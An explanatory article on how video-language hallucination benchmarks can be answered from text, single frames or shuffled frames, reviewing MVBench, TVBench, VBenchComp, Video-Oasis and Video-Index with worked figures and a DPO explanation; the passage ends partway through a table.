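# Single-frame and static-scene shortcuts in video hallucination benchmarks

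## What a video question can be answered from, and how this is tested

A video-language model is a language model that takes text and sampled video frames as input and answers in text. Like other language models, it sometimes makes false statements. A video hallucination is an answer or description that the video does not support. For example, the model may name an object that never appears, report an action that nobody performs, or put two real events in the wrong order.

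Researchers measure how often video models hallucinate using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of clips with questions and an answer key. A model can answer many video questions correctly from the wording alone or from a single frame, so it is often unsafe to conclude from a higher score that the model has become better at following what happens in a clip, as developers tend to do. The problem is most serious for preference tuning, a kind of training that developers use to reduce hallucination and then judge by these same scores.

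### How a clip reaches the model

The models receive a video as a series of still images. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for the open model family of the same name. The software takes two frames per second, up to a cap of 128 frames for most of the training and 384 at evaluation. If a clip is too long for that rate, the software spreads the allowed frames evenly over its length and always includes the last one. At evaluation, the cap takes effect after 192 seconds, and an hour-long recording yields roughly one frame every nine seconds. A four-second event can fall between two of those frames, and even a model that reads sequences well cannot then recover it. Even the fullest input in the tests below therefore leaves out part of the video.

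A neural network called a vision encoder converts each frame into a grid of feature vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small patch. A connector pools the vectors of neighbouring patches (three by three for Molmo2's video frames) and converts the result into visual tokens, vectors that the language model can process alongside its tokens for pieces of words. The language model then processes the frames, the question and any answer options as one long sequence.

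A still image does not show when in the clip it occurred, so designers have to supply the time separately. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the earlier Qwen2-VL did this by giving every visual token three position numbers, for time, height and width, with the time number rising with each frame. Qwen2.5-VL tied the time number to actual seconds. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says this produced very large and sparse numbers for long videos, and the newer model instead puts a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. Molmo2 also mixes written timestamps in with its visual tokens. A model therefore receives information about order in several ways at once, and anyone who scrambles the frames has to decide what to do with the timestamps and position numbers.

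### An invented clip

Suppose a twelve-second clip shows a man in a kitchen. A blue pot and a red pot stand on the stove with their lids on. He lifts the blue lid, looks in and puts it back, and then does the same with the red one. A hallucination question is often a yes-or-no question about something that may or may not have happened, and three such questions about this clip could be:

- Does the man ride a bicycle up the kitchen wall?
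- Does the scene take place on a beach?
- Does the man lift the red lid before the blue one?

A model can answer the first question without the clip by using its language prior, which is what it expects to be true from text alone. It can answer the second from any frame, since the stove is in all of them. The stove is a static cue, meaning an object, place or pose that is visible in a single frame and reveals the answer. The third question requires the order of events. Some frames show the blue lid in the air and others show the red one, but no frame shows which came first, because both pots end up as they began.

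Only the lid question tests temporal grounding, meaning that its answer depends on what happens across frames and in what order. *TimeLens* (2025) uses the same term for a separate task, finding the start and end time of a described event. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, use it loosely for responses based on the relevant part of the video. Below, the term always has the first meaning.

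The correct answer to all three questions is no, so a model that always answers no gets full marks. Some benchmarks guard against this with paired accuracy, which counts a group of linked questions as correct only if the model answers all of them correctly.

A model can sometimes also answer a question about order without the video, because many events have a usual order. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, gave three commercial models from 2024 a list of events from an instructional video and had them put the events in order. They then rearranged the events in the video, which changed the correct answer. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o got the whole order right for 40.8% of the original videos and 2.1% of the rearranged ones. In 80% of the cases where it went from right to wrong, it gave the same order both times. The model was probably giving the order in which such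 activities normally happen. Some of the drop may have come from the oddness of the rearranged videos, but confusion alone would be unlikely to produce the same answer so often.

### Four inputs and the differences between them

Researchers test what a model's score depends on by asking it the same questions with four different inputs. The blind baseline is its accuracy without the video, when it gets only the question and options, or those plus black frames. The single-frame baseline is its accuracy with one frame instead of the whole video. In the shuffled-frame test, the model gets all the sampled frames in random order, and in the normal test it gets them in their true order.

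The third input is included for questions like this one about the kitchen clip: "Does the man open both pots?" Answering this question requires at least two frames, one from each half of the clip, but their order doesn't matter.

| Question | No video | One frame | Shuffled frames | Ordered frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle up the wall? | answerable | answerable | answerable | answerable |
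| On a beach? | guess | answerable | answerable | answerable |
| Opens both pots? | guess | guess | answerable | answerable |
| Red lid before blue? | guess | guess | guess | answerable |

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no questions: 40 of the bicycle kind, 30 of the beach kind, 10 of the both-pots kind and 20 of the lid kind. A model that makes no mistakes, and guesses when the input doesn't determine the answer, will score about 70% with no video, 85% with one frame, 90% with shuffled frames and 100% with ordered frames. A model that can't use frame order but is otherwise the same would score about 90% on the normal test, which would look excellent on most leaderboards.

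Two differences summarise such results. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, defines them as follows:

multi-frame gain = accuracy with ordered frames − accuracy with one frame

order gain = accuracy with ordered frames − accuracy with shuffled frames

In the invented benchmark, the multi-frame gain is 15 points and the order gain is 10. The other 5 points come from having more frames, whatever their order. Rahman's measurements include a real case of the both-pots kind. On questions about speed in TempCompass, a benchmark of short clips, the multi-frame gain was 11 points for both the Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL models, but the order gain was 5 points for Molmo2 and 1 point for Qwen3-VL. These models needed several frames to judge speed but hardly needed them in order.

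Each of these measurements mixes several effects. A blind baseline above chance may come from the language prior or from a pattern in the answer options, such as the correct one being the longest. Sadhu and Cooper (2026) point out in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* that the blind baseline also depends on answer format. Their scoring program counts any answer it cannot parse as wrong, so a model that declines to pick an option when it has no video can score below chance. Training that merely teaches the model to pick an option will therefore raise its blind baseline.

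The single-frame baseline depends heavily on which frame is used. Rahman used the first frame of each clip, which tends to show which event came first and so helps answer questions about order. The effect is visible on TempCompass's order questions, where the Qwen3-VL models had a multi-frame gain of 21 points and an order gain of 30, so they did better with one frame than with all the frames shuffled. A frame from the middle of the clip avoids this leak, though it may miss the object the question is about.

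The order gain can understate or overstate how well a model reasons about time. Sadhu and Cooper note that physical states can reveal the sequence even after shuffling. For example, if one frame shows a whole egg and another shows it broken, the whole egg came first. A model may reason correctly about time in such a case and show no order gain. A model may also lose some accuracy on a shuffled video because the input is unusual. Rahman runs the shuffled test both with the timestamps left in their original places and with the timestamps moved along with their frames. In the second version, a model can still read the true order from the timestamps. Reversing the frames is a further test that reveals some of what shuffling cannot.

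An order gain near zero can mean either that the questions do not need order, or that they do and the model cannot use it. A model that guesses on every lid question will score about 50% whether the frames are ordered or shuffled, so both accuracies have to be reported along with their difference. The gain may also vary with the random order used. Rahman repeated the main shuffled conditions with three different random orders and treats whole-benchmark differences under about 2.5 points as noise.

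Researchers can also use the four inputs to classify individual questions. In *DementiaCare-Bench*, a set of 2,023 questions about caregiving videos, Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on each question five times with each input, reordering the answer options between runs. They counted an input as sufficient only if all five answers were correct, and labeled each question with the least input that was sufficient. They had written 77.7% of the questions to require ordered frames, but by this measure only 34.8% did. The labels depend on GPT-4o, and another model might use other shortcuts. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that an author's intention is poor evidence of what a question requires.

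### Taking chance out

Many papers report the shuffled-frame test as the share of full-video accuracy that a model retains when the frames are out of order. This makes models look less dependent on order than they are, because some of the retained accuracy comes from guessing.

Take invented figures for a three-option test, with 50% accuracy on the full video, 37% on shuffled frames and 33% for pure chance. The model retains 37/50, or 74%, of its raw accuracy. But it was only ever 17 points above chance, and after shuffling it is 4 points above, so it retains 4/17, or about 24%, of what it could do beyond guessing. A model reduced to blind guessing would still retain 66% by the raw measure. The corrected share is

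(shuffled accuracy − chance) / (full-video accuracy − chance)

and it becomes unstable when the full-video accuracy is itself close to chance, which is one reason to give the plain point difference as well.

Ahn and colleagues call the uncorrected ratio normalized accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, they report 83.7% on TVBench, a benchmark whose designers tried to rule out single-frame and shuffling shortcuts. Rahman puts chance on TVBench at 31.5%. If we assume for illustration that the model's full-video accuracy is 45%, subtracting chance lowers the ratio to about 46%. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute first-person videos, the same model's uncorrected ratio is 99.4%, and subtracting chance would change it very little unless the full-video score was near chance.

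A single paper can use both conventions. In *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 benchmarks, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) subtract chance when they measure how well a shortcut performs. But their headline figure for shuffling, a median of 96% across 51 benchmarks, is a share of raw accuracy.

### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model to favour the better of two responses to the same input. An older recipe first trains a separate reward model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to push the scores up. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which trains on the pairs directly with an ordinary classification loss. For video, Li and colleagues write it as

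$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(V,q,r^+,r^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+\mid V,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^+\mid V,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^-\mid V,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^-\mid V,q)}\right)\right)\right]$$

V is the video, q the question, r⁺ the preferred response and r⁻ the rejected one. 𝒟 is the collection of such examples, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ(r | V, q) is the probability that the model being trained, with adjustable weights θ, gives to response r. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference model; Li and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.3.

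*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how the two ratios can replace the missing reward model. If R is the reward for a response, the best model that stays close to the reference gives each response a probability of π_ref · exp(R/β) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for R gives β times the logarithm of the ratio, plus β log Z. Z is the same for both responses to a given video and question, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it, and σ turns the difference into the probability that r⁺ is the better response.

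At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of r⁺ and halves that of r⁻, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.51 with β at 0.3.

The video appears in every term of this formula, but the loss falls when the gap between the two responses widens for any reason. If the preferred responses in the training data are generally more cautious than the rejected ones, the model can learn caution from the text alone. If they differ in which objects they name, one frame may be enough to tell them apart. The model has to use temporal order only when that order determines which response is right and no easier difference separates the two. Li and colleagues obtain their rejected responses by giving a model irrelevant frames or too few of the relevant ones, so the contrast is in content and not directly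 in sequence.

When a tuned model scores higher on a hallucination benchmark, comparing its accuracy under the four conditions can suggest what improved. If its score rises from 60% to 66% and its blind baseline also rises by six points, the improvement may have nothing to do with the video. A rise that first appears with one frame suggests better recognition of scenes and objects, and one that first appears with shuffled frames suggests better use of evidence scattered over the clip. Better use of order should produce a larger order gain, but the order gain also grows when shuffled accuracy falls, so that needs to be checked too.

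## Older question sets and MVBench answered from one frame or from text

One-frame tests are older than today's video-language models. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues, 2022) recounts that in action recognition, where a program has to name the activity in a short clip, a swimming pool in view was often enough to identify diving. Later collections of clips made the activity harder to guess from the scene. In 2022 two groups applied one-frame tests to tasks that combine video with language. Their models and scores are long out of date, but their test designs still help interpret one-frame scores.

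### Two experiments from 2022

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, trained a model called Singularity on one randomly chosen frame per video. At test time it received 12 frames per clip, or 32 for one dataset with longer clips. It encoded each frame separately, then used all of them together to match the clip with a text. Singularity could therefore use evidence from the whole clip, but its input didn't mark the order of the frames, so its scores resemble those from a shuffled-frame test more than those from a single-frame baseline.

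Lei and colleagues used six datasets. MSRVTT, DiDeMo and ActivityNet Captions test retrieval, which means finding the video that matches a written description. MSRVTT-QA and ActivityNet-QA contain open-ended questions, and in MSRVTT-MC the model picks the best of five captions. The larger Singularity model ranked the right video first for 53.9% of the descriptions in DiDeMo and 47.1% in ActivityNet Captions, compared with 42.8% and 40.5% for CLIP4Clip, which trained on 64 frames per video. On MSRVTT, CLIP4Clip was half a point ahead. Compared with the best multi-frame models on the other three datasets, Singularity was 0.8 points behind on MSRVTT-QA, 1.7 points ahead on ActivityNet-QA and level on MSRVTT-MC.

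The competing models differed from Singularity in much besides the number of frames. Lei and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by building a four-frame version of Singularity, with a small added network that receives the position of each frame. This version also had some extra training on video, yet its results on the six datasets ranged from 0.8 points worse to 1.8 points better than the one-frame model's. The one-frame model did this well only after large-scale pre-training. Without pre-training, it scored 6.1 points below the four-frame version on MSRVTT retrieval. A weak model can therefore make a dataset look more dependent on several frames than it is.

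Lei and colleagues used Something-Something v2, a collection of clips of fine-grained actions, for a test meant to require more than static cues. In one task, the model has to find clips that fit a template such as "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", which names no object. In the other, the text also names the object. The one-frame model ranked a fitting clip first for 42.0% of the templates, and the four-frame version did so for 77.0%. When the text named the objects, the scores were 36.4% and 44.1%. Frame order clearly helps with the templates, but 42.0% is still high for a model without it, since each template fits only 12 of the 2,088 test clips and a random ranking would put a fitting clip first less than 1% of the time. Hand positions and typical settings probably narrow down the action.

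Buch and colleagues restricted the model to one frame at test time as well, and they let it choose the frame. Their method, the atemporal probe, works in four steps:

1. It draws a small random set of frames from the video.
2. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, turns each frame and each text into a vector. Its weights stay frozen throughout.
3. A small selector network looks at the frame vectors as an unordered set, along with the question, and passes on exactly one of them unchanged.
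4. The answer is the option whose text vector is most similar to the chosen frame's vector.

Only the selector learns, using the correct answers in the training data.

A random frame may be blurred or may miss the relevant moment, so a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the question needs more than one frame. In the kitchen clip, for example, most frames don't show the red lid in the air, and a model given one of those has to guess the answer to "Does the man look inside the red pot?" A selector that finds the right frame makes the question easy. The random-frame score therefore understates how many questions can be answered from one frame, and the probe gives a higher, more informative lower bound. It is only a lower bound because a better image model might succeed where CLIP fails. Unlike an ordinary one-frame test, the probe compares several frames before choosing one, so its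 choice could carry a little information about the others. Keeping the selector small limits this advantage.

Buch and colleagues found that the probe outperformed recent video-language models on standard benchmarks. Even in NExT-QA, whose questions cover causes and sequences of events, it answered a fair number of "why" questions by recognising objects and scenes. They then used its failures to identify the NExT-QA questions that cannot be answered from a single frame. On those questions, models that use motion had a clearer lead over image-based models than they did on the full set.

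Much larger models later showed the same weakness in NExT-QA. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) tested Tarsier-34B, an open video model, on the benchmark's five-option questions. The model scored 47.6% from the text alone, 71.3% with one random frame, 78.5% with shuffled frames and 79.0% with the ordered video.

### MVBench

Cores and colleagues mainly targeted MVBench, a set of 4,000 multiple-choice questions in 20 tasks. Its designers took question types for still images and added change over time to each. *MVBench* (2023) claims that a model cannot effectively solve these tasks from a single frame. Recent papers still accept this description. *VAPOR* (2026) uses all 4,000 questions and describes them as requiring understanding beyond one frame, and *Improving Video Question Answering through query-based frame selection* (2026) calls the benchmark ideal for going beyond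 static understanding.

The table shows how two models from 2024 scored on MVBench and on TVBench, which Cores and colleagues built as a replacement for MVBench. They put chance accuracy on TVBench at 33.3%, slightly above Rahman's figure.

| Model and benchmark | Chance | Text only | One random frame | Shuffled frames | Ordered frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MVBench | 27.3 | 38.2 | 48.5 | 56.8 | 60.5 |
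| Tarsier-34B, MVBench | 27.3 | 35.7 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TVBench | 33.3 | 33.6 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 47.6 |
| Tarsier-34B, TVBench | 33.3 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 55.5 |

On MVBench, the order gain is 3.7 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Tarsier. After subtracting chance, Gemini retains 89% of its accuracy when the frames are out of order, and Tarsier retains 84%. Most of their above-chance accuracy therefore does not depend on frame order, though having several frames does help, with a multi-frame gain of 12 points for Gemini and 22.5 for Tarsier.

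GPT-4o scores 47.8% from one frame and only 49.1% from the video. This small gain must come partly from GPT-4o's own difficulty with video, because Tarsier's much higher score shows that many of the remaining questions can be answered with more frames.

The text-only scores are 8 to 11 points above chance over the whole benchmark and far higher on some tasks. On four tasks that Cores and colleagues singled out, Gemini averaged 62.3% without the video and 63.7% with it. On one of these, which requires telling an action from its opposite, Gemini scored 85.5% without the video and 64.5% with it. Tarsier scored 66.0% without the video and 97.0% with it on the same questions. Many answers in this task can be guessed from the wording, but a model can still do better with the video.

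Cores and colleagues traced the text-only scores to three sources.

ChatGPT helped generate the questions and answers for 11 of MVBench's 20 tasks. In the task on opposite actions, it produced impossible options, such as removing something *into* something, and the option "not sure", which is never correct. A question in another task asks what entertaining thing a dog did, but only one of the four options mentions a dog. In another case, one option paraphrases the question.

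**Unbalanced answers.** The correct answer is "3" in 90 of the 200 action-counting questions and "9" in only one, so a program that always answers "3" would score 45.0%. Without the video, GPT-4o answered "3" 88 times and scored 44.0%. The best video model in the comparison scored 46.5%.

Some questions are about television series, and a model can answer them by using world knowledge of the series and the character names in the options alone.

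Removing the answer options does not stop models from answering some questions without the video. On three open-ended datasets, including the MSRVTT-QA and ActivityNet-QA sets that Lei and colleagues had used, GPT-4o got between 23% and 29% right from the question alone, with GPT-3.5 as the grader. The wording of some questions suggests the answer, such as one that asks the colour of the trousers of a person in black clothes. The grader is another source of error. Llama 3 marked 47.8% of its own text-only answers on MSRVTT-QA correct, while GPT-3.5 accepted 23.9% of Llama 3's answers.

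### How Cores and colleagues rebuilt the questions

TVBench has ten tasks, most of them adapted from MVBench. The main change is that, wherever possible, Cores and colleagues made the wrong options describe things the video also shows, so that recognising the content no longer reveals the answer. In the action-order task, the question is always what the person did first, and both options are actions from the clip. In the scene-change task, they kept the original question and correct answer but replaced the wrong options, which had included scenes that never occur, with a single option that gives the same two scenes in reverse order. For the opposite-actions task, they chose pairs such as putting on and taking off a jacket.

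TVBench replaces the generated questions with fixed templates. For example, it asks whether the amusing part comes at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or throughout, rather than what amusing thing the dog did. Several tasks use the same set of options for every question, with each option correct equally often. The object-counting questions ask how many objects are moving at a particular moment, and Cores and colleagues kept only those where ignoring the moment would give the wrong number. They dropped the questions about television episodes.

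The paper reports that the benchmark has 2,654 questions, although its video counts for each task add up to 2,525. Fourteen people answered a sample of 400 questions and got 94.8% right.

The text-only and one-frame scores in the table are within about three points of chance, which is good evidence that the repair worked on average. Some tasks still allow shortcuts. When asked what a person did first, GPT-4o scored 62.1% from one random frame, where chance is 50%. It may have recognised an action that usually comes first, or received a frame from early in the clip.

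Tarsier kept only 21% of its above-chance accuracy on TVBench when the video frames were shuffled, and it fell below chance when they were reversed. But the average includes tasks on which Tarsier fails even with the frames in order. It scored 24.5% on sequences of first-person actions, where chance is 25%, and 32.1% on following a hidden object through a shuffling game, where chance is 33.3%. People scored at least 90% on both. The questions in such tasks plainly require order, so the small gain from ordered frames reflects the model's inability to do them.

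### Black screens and a four-step comparison

Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, brought these tests up to newer models and applied them to individual questions. For a question q, the Visual Dependency Gap is

$$\mathrm{VDG}(q) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct with video}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct with black screen}]$$

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The gap is +1 if the model needs the video, −1 if the video leads it astray, and 0 if the video makes no difference. The average over a benchmark is simply full-video accuracy minus the blind baseline.

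A gap of zero between a model's results with the video and with a black screen can mean that it was right both times or wrong both times. On 600 questions from Video-MME, a general video benchmark, Lee's three main models needed the video for 31% on average, were right both times on 30% and wrong both times on 32%. Lee concludes that 70% of the questions are answerable regardless of visual input, but that figure includes the ones the models missed both times. With a black screen, the models answered about 37% correctly.

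Lee also tested these three models on 462 MVBench questions from nine tasks. The models scored between 46.0% and 47.6% with a black screen, and between 66.2% and 74.2% with the video. On questions about unexpected actions, which come from the same task as the question about the dog, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 86% with or without the video, and Qwen2-VL-7B did slightly better without it.

With a black screen, LLaVA-Video-7B showed the sharpest contrast between tasks, answering 86% of the questions about scene transitions correctly but 28% of those about changes in an object's state. The gap was smaller for Qwen2-VL-7B (62% and 34%) and InternVL2-8B (66% and 54%). Each percentage is based on 50 questions.

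Lee points out that a preference for particular answer letters can't explain the difference, because the correct letters are more unevenly distributed in the state-change questions. Lee suggests that the scene-transition questions give the answer away by naming the thing they ask about. TVBench attributes the problem to the wrong options instead. Cores and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers and replaced only the wrong options. Their five models then scored between 49.7% and 55.1% from text alone, with chance at 50%.

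One row of Lee's main table of task types is wrong, probably because of a copying error. For Video-MME's Temporal Reasoning questions, the table gives gaps of 0.25, 0.16 and 0.18 for the three models, which nearly repeat the Action Reasoning row above. Lee's text says the gap is close to zero, between 0.00 and 0.09. The supplement supports the text for these models. It lists how many questions each model got right only with the video and how many only with the black screen, and the differences give gaps of −0.02, 0.08 and 0.09. Not all the other models have a gap this small. In Lee's wider comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a gap of 0.225 on the same task.

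Lee then tested sixteen open models on the Video-MME questions with four inputs: a black screen as the blind baseline, one random frame repeated for the length of the video, shuffled frames, and frames in their original order. Going from one frame to shuffled frames added between 7.5 and 18.5 points for most models, but less than 4 for the three Qwen3-VL models. Restoring the order changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +7.8 points, with an average of about 2.3.

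Lee overstates this result in concluding that no current architecture uses temporal order at the test's sampling rate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 5.8 points from order and the 72-billion-parameter version gained 7.8. Both gains are well above the standard error, which would be only about 1.8 points on 600 questions even if a fifth of the answers changed between the two conditions. The test also gave order little chance to matter. Only 100 of the questions were Temporal Reasoning questions, and the models received one frame every four seconds, up to 32 frames, so they missed many brief events. Lee tried up to 24 frames per second on the Temporal Reasoning questions and found that the gap between video and black screen hardly grew. But that experiment had no shuffled condition, so it cannot show whether order became more useful at higher rates.

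The small gains are better evidence about Video-MME than about the models. On TVBench, whose questions depend on frame order, comparable models' scores drop far more when the frames are out of order.

### Models that never trained on video

Some of those losses occur in models that have never trained on a real video. In *How Important are Videos for Training Video LLMs?*, Lydakis, Hermans and colleagues (2025) tested two models on TVBench. Both were built with LongVU, a method that trains on text, then images, then video, and both were tested before the video stage. The models did not at first answer in the multiple-choice format, so Lydakis and colleagues gave them a single training step on artificial videos, each a series of unrelated captioned photographs with a question about their order.

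| Model | Training | Ordered frames | Shuffled frames | Order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | images | 45.6 | 38.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | images and video | 51.2 | 38.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | images | 50.5 | 40.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | images and video | 55.8 | 39.7 | 16.1 |

Both image-trained models score well above chance, which is 33.3%. Shuffling the frames removes much of their advantage, so they are not exploiting the kind of leak that affects MVBench. Video training added about five points to each model's score. It also raised the gain from seeing frames in order, but more than half of that gain was present before video training.

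Lydakis and colleagues then trained the image-only models on 100,000 of the artificial videos, repeating each photograph for several frames and shifting it slightly to imitate movement. The Llama model reached 53.5%, higher than the version trained on real video. The Qwen model reached 51.9%, about four points below its video-trained version. The video-trained models were trained on roughly 550,000 real videos.

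It is an open question how a model trained without video learns to use frame order. One plausible explanation is that it recognises what each frame shows and then processes the frames as a sequence, as language models do with text. Many TVBench questions could be answered this way. For example, a model can tell which of two scenes came first by identifying both and knowing their positions in the sequence, without any particular understanding of movement. The image-trained Llama model's score on the task about the direction of moving objects seems harder to explain this way. It scored 77.6%, against 26.3% with shuffled frames. However, the videos in this task show simple computer-generated objects, and the image training included very similar pictures. Lydakis and colleagues lacked the computing resources to retrain the model without them.

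A benchmark that resists one-frame and shuffling shortcuts can show that a model uses frame order, but not that it learned to do so from video. The order gain, which is the difference in accuracy between ordered and shuffled clips, can even rise when the model gets no better at handling order. Suppose a model follows sequences well but confuses red with blue. It has to guess whether the man lifted the red lid first, with or without shuffling. If training on still images teaches it the colours, its accuracy will rise on the ordered clip but stay at chance on the shuffled one. Preference tuning could produce the same pattern by improving how a model recognises objects in single frames.

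## Video-Oasis and Video-Index: two audits of 2026

Cores and colleagues rebuilt one benchmark, and Lee tested two. Other researchers have run similar tests on many benchmarks at once to find out how common the shortcuts are. Two of these audits, Video-Oasis and Video-Index, appeared in 2026. An older audit, VBenchComp, uses a simpler rule, which makes it easier to see how much the result depends on the rule.

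### VBenchComp

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer the questions of seven benchmarks with different inputs. VBenchComp then puts each question into the first group that fits:

1. *LLM-answerable*, if both models are right without the video.
2. *Semantic*, if both models are right with the frames in order and again after each of two random shuffles.
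3. *Temporal*, if at least one model is right with ordered frames but wrong after shuffling.
4. *Others*, for everything else. These questions may be too hard for both models, badly written, or dependent on sound.

| Benchmark | Questions | LLM-answerable | Semantic | Temporal | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 34.8% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
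| Video-MME | 2,700 | 31.1% | 30.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| Perception Test | 19,140 | 19.0% | 32.8% | 16.3% | 31.9% |
| LongVideoBench | 1,337 | 27.2% | 23.0% | 17.6% | 32.2% |
| MLVU | 2,174 | 28.6% | 29.6% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| LVBench | 1,549 | 9.0% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 47.3% |

In six of the seven benchmarks, at least half of the questions are LLM-answerable or Semantic. Only 15% of all questions are Temporal. The Semantic group would also include questions that need more than one frame, such as "Does the man open both pots?", so its size doesn't show how many questions a single frame can answer.

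The rule sets a stricter test for shortcuts than for temporal dependence. A Semantic question needs six correct answers out of six, while a change in one model's answers can make a question Temporal. If both models guessed at random among four options every time, one in 16 questions would count as LLM-answerable by luck, and between about 25% and 39% would count as Temporal, depending on whether a model has to fail after both shuffles or only one. Real models repeat their answers much more than that, so the true error is probably smaller, but some of the 15% may be questions on which a model's answers were merely inconsistent. Feng and colleagues warn that the sorting relies heavily on two models and may carry those models' biases.

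The groups help break down a score. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B 61.8%, a lead of 20 questions out of 500. The LLM-answerable group accounts for 17 of those 20. LLaVA-Video did better on the Temporal group, by 46.7% to 37.8%, but that group has only 45 questions, so the difference is four answers. That is too few to support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen2-VL has weaker temporal understanding.

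When Feng and colleagues dropped the LLM-answerable and Others groups, the models' ranking stayed much the same. Shortcuts can therefore inflate every model's score without much effect on the ranking. But the reduced set still has about two Semantic questions for every Temporal one, so the stable ranking is weak evidence of which model handles temporal order best.

Ahn and colleagues found similar results with the shuffled-frame test on nine benchmarks, where both the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their raw accuracy. On LongVideoBench, both did slightly better with the frames shuffled.

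### Video-Oasis

In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the shortcut questions from 14 existing benchmarks and then tested models on the remaining questions. They began with 24,416 questions and looked for those that a model can answer without visual input or without temporal context. All the testing uses open-source models, so other researchers can repeat it on new benchmarks.

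Three of their examples show what the tests catch. One question gives the purchase price of some shares, their value when the owner died, the heir's sale price, the tax rate and the rule to apply, then asks for the tax. The answer, 15% of $30 or $4.50 per share, can be calculated without the video. Another asks how a video organises the story of Che Guevara, which is clear from the narration. A third asks about the weather and can be answered from one sunny frame.

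The narration example differs a little from the others because someone who answers by listening has understood part of the video. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to test, and it does count in a benchmark of visual understanding.

Lim and colleagues look for agreement among three models and add a human check. Requiring agreement reduces the effect of lucky guesses, because a single model guessing among four options gets a quarter of the questions right, while three models guessing independently would all be right on only 1.6%. However, models trained on similar data tend to make similar guesses, so the reduction is smaller in practice.

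The first version of the paper kept 11,332 questions, with 5,199 videos, and removed 54% of the questions. The abstract of a later version puts the share removed at 55%. Both figures combine questions that need no visual input with questions that need visual input but not temporal information, so neither is the share that a model can answer without visual input.

The surviving questions fall into five types: fine-grained perception, spatial understanding, changes over time, cause and effect, and the overall story. About half, or a little under a quarter of the original 24,416, concern changes over time, such as the sequence in which someone opens and pours from a jar. A spatial question, such as where the stairs are in relation to the fireplace, may require views from several frames, but their order hardly matters. Lim and colleagues call all the surviving questions "video-native", so the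 term covers more than questions that test temporal grounding.

On the remaining questions, where chance is 25.6%, GPT-4o scored 27.5%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 29.2% and Eagle2.5, an open model designed for long inputs, 34.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7% overall and 50.9% on changes over time. The abstract describes the best models as barely exceeding random guessing. That description fits GPT-4o but hardly fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 21 points above chance. Stronger models have come out since.

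The filter itself also causes part of the fall in accuracy, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to missing ability. Suppose a model tends to pick the longest option. When that option is correct, the question looks solvable without the video and the filter removes it. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones where the longest option is wrong, and a model with the same tendency will do badly on them even if it understands the video as well as before.

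Another experiment by Lim and colleagues gives their labels some independent support. They took 2,945 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant part of the video. Their tests had labeled 1,885 of these as shortcuts and kept the other 1,060. Eagle2.5 answered the questions once normally and once with the relevant part pointed out.

| Questions | Normal input | Relevant part given | Change |
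|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as shortcuts | 78.0% | 80.8% | +2.8 |
| Kept by Video-Oasis | 35.0% | 50.8% | +15.8 |

Knowing where to look helped much more on the kept questions than on the shortcut questions. Some of this difference arises because the model already scored 78% on the shortcut questions, which left less room to improve. The help removed 13% of the errors on the shortcut questions and 24% of those on the kept questions. This gap is smaller than the table suggests, but it is in the direction one would expect if the labels are sound. The comparison only concerns finding the right moment, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the order of events.

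### The five levels of Video-Index

In *Video-Index*, Song and colleagues treat the problem as one of security. They define an "attacker" as any method that answers a benchmark's questions without the full video, and they judge a benchmark by how hard it is to pass this way. They ran the attacks on 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks that don't require sound, using up to 300 questions from each.

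The attackers come in five levels, and each level keeps all the attackers of the levels before it.

| Level | What the new attackers receive | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|---|
| Option | the answer options, or only the commonest position of the right answer | 17 |
| Text | the question and the options | 13 |
| Pool | other questions from the benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
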